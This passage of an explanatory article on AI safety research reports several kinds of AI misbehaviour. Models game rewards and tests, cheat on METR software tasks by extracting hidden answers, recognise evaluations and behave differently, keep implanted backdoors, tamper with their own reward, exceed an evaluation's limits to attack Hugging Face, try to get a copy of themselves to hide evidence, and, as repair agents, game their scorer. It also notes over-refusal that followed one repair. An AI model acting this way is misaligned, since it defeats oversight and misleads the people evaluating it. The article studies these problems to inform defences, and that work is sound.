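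Other methods train models to be open about their behavior. Turpin and colleagues trained models to acknowledge misleading cues in a prompt before reinforcement learning began, which greatly reduced the number of undetected exploits. Joglekar and colleagues asked a model for a separate report after each task and rewarded the report's honesty independently of the task's result. According to the survey, models then reliably reported their own exploits. But the honesty reward is itself a proxy, so someone still has to check the reports against what the models did.

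### When a model recognises the test

A synthetic environment can reveal a failure only if the model behaves there as it would elsewhere. Suppose a model exploits flaws in 30% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests, developers will measure an exploitation rate of 6%. Retraining could reduce this figure by stopping the exploitation or by teaching the model to recognise tests more often. If the model learned to recognise 98% of tests but otherwise behaved the same, the measured rate would fall to 0.6% while the rate in real tasks stayed at 30%.

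Training can unintentionally increase this kind of recognition. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Such a rise makes good test results harder to interpret, though it does not prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test.

Abdelnabi and Salem, whose work the survey also covers, tested for a causal effect by finding internal activations associated with awareness of being tested and changing them directly. Harmful behaviour rose by up to 20 percentage points, whereas telling the model that a scenario had no real consequences had no such effect. The experiment supports the claim that these activations influence behaviour. It does not prove, as the survey says it does, that deceptive intent has moved into the network's deeper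 layers, because changing the activations may also alter other things the model represents.

Retraining on failures can make a model better at telling tests from real use. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave unsafely only when they saw a trigger that suggested deployment. The behaviour survived later safety training, and in some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger and hiding the behaviour. The researchers implanted this behaviour, so the experiment shows that it can persist but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

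This problem especially affects generated environments. If every simulated shop has the same page layout or the same invented customers, a model can recognize the test from those details. More realistic environments would help, but a generator that produces thousands of them from one template may repeat clues that its designers never notice.

### Solutions that nobody planned for

A model can also defeat a test openly, by finding a solution that the test's designers had not considered. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, saw this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It counts a solution as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

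GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with this setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
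| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, although they come from the same attempts. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on such work.

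If a developer's generated training environment had rewarded each of these "successes", training would have reinforced the cheating. METR looked for cheating, but it could correct its results only for the cases it detected. It also notes that instructions and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its agents went beyond the boundaries of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

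METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, since a developer that catches and reports it would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because doing so would pressure the model to hide its intentions there. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

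### Do repairs spread as well as exploits?

Models that learn to exploit rewards in one setting can also exploit them in others. The survey cites Taylor and colleagues, who trained models on examples of harmless reward exploitation and found that the models then exploited rewards in new environments. Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments where exploits became easier and more serious. Success with the simple exploits made later ones more likely, and models sometimes tampered with their own reward without being trained to.

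Repairs would keep pace more easily if they spread in the same way. The REFORM experiment with reward models gave limited support for this, as its repairs also helped against four kinds of alteration that it had not searched for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide a broader test, in which AI systems develop the repairs. The ten target failures are:

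- sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief),
- jailbreaks (harmful requests in a disguised form),
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data),
- power seeking,
- deception,
- hallucination,
- social bias,
- privacy violations,
- reward hacking,
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared its result with the others. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' own data.

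The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, instead of the 33% an arithmetic mean would give. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability in mathematics, knowledge or following instructions.

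For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they usually reduced the failure in longer conversations with an automated auditor. These gains depended on variety in training, since the method did not generalise when the agents worked with only one benchmark. This fits the Go results, where training on a few forms of the cyclic attack left the program vulnerable to others. Unlike the Go adversaries, however, the unseen benchmarks and the auditor did not adapt to the repaired models over days of training. The experiment therefore shows that repairs can carry over to unfamiliar tests of a known failure, but not whether they would withstand a new search for attacks.

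### How well automated repair works

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had at least a year of experience in AI safety and were given up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake that idea. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods and the researchers could not. Taking the best of about 150 noisy scores also tends to exaggerate the agents' result.

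The difference in cost may matter more than the difference in score. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours each cost about $960, excluding the cost of training the target models. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid.

They also let Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the search had optimised for scores on this type of audit, so the result is better evidence about the failures the audit covers than about safety in general.

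The repairing agents were also scored on a proxy, and some of them exploited it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score could manipulate the evaluation or choose its results selectively.

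They list other limits too. Public benchmarks and automated audits only approximate behaviour in real use, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. The experiments did not test whether a repair survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as it would have to in a long contest with an optimiser. An agent also has no score to improve when a failure is unknown or too rare to measure. Some failures may appear only after days of work by an agent, so each test of a repair for them would take far longer than 30 minutes.

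*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much AI safety research involves loosely defined questions whose answers are hard to check. Even if automated researchers are honest, their work on these questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by choosing failures that already have benchmarks. Their success is thus strongest for failures that people can describe and measure, but a contest with an optimiser also produces failures that nobody has described yet.

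### The advantages of each side

In Go, successful adversaries usually needed much less compute than the defender's total training. Within the nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, and a developer preparing for future attacks has to do both. Adv-RM needed only two rounds before its own attack stopped working, but it still tripled the compute required for training. The automated repair experiments suggest that developing a remedy can take few resources once someone has a good measure of the failure, so searching for unknown failures may continue to take more.

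Developers have better access to their models than most opponents do. They can inspect internal activations, calculate gradients and read reasoning that users never see. This advantage did not protect KataGo, which the Go adversaries beat without access to its weights, but it can help developers find failures that tests alone would miss. METR says that checking whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide. An outside evaluator may therefore be unable to confirm that a developer's repairs worked.

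Repairs accumulate if developers keep old failures in the training data, as they did in the nine rounds in Go. The adversary's skills accumulated too, since each new adversary could generally beat the earlier defenders. For language models, the survey's examples suggest that a habit of exploiting rewards can carry over from one task to another. Repairs can also interfere with each other. ARES produced many more refusals of harmless requests when its repair data included no examples of them, and the nine rounds made KataGo weaker in ordinary games. More repairs therefore help only if developers keep testing for old failures and side effects.

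KataGo had to face an adversary that could train for as long as its designers wished. Developers have an advantage because they can stop training a policy before it moves far from the answers the reward model was trained on. In the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, stopping at half the ideal distance keeps 75% of the maximum gain, while stopping at twice the ideal distance loses all of it. It is therefore better to stop too early than too late, but developers still need some estimate of the ideal distance, which they can't get from the proxy's score.

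Developers can also let a reward model abstain. When two evaluators disagree or an answer looks unfamiliar, the system can withhold the reward or ask a person to judge. As with unseen shifts, this limits the possible loss but doesn't eliminate it. It also means giving up good answers that are unusual.

Neither option restrains an optimiser that the developer doesn't control. A company can't decide how long other people search for a jailbreak, though it can end its own training run. For such cases, Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the model while an adversary is still learning to exploit it, but they did not test this approach in Go.
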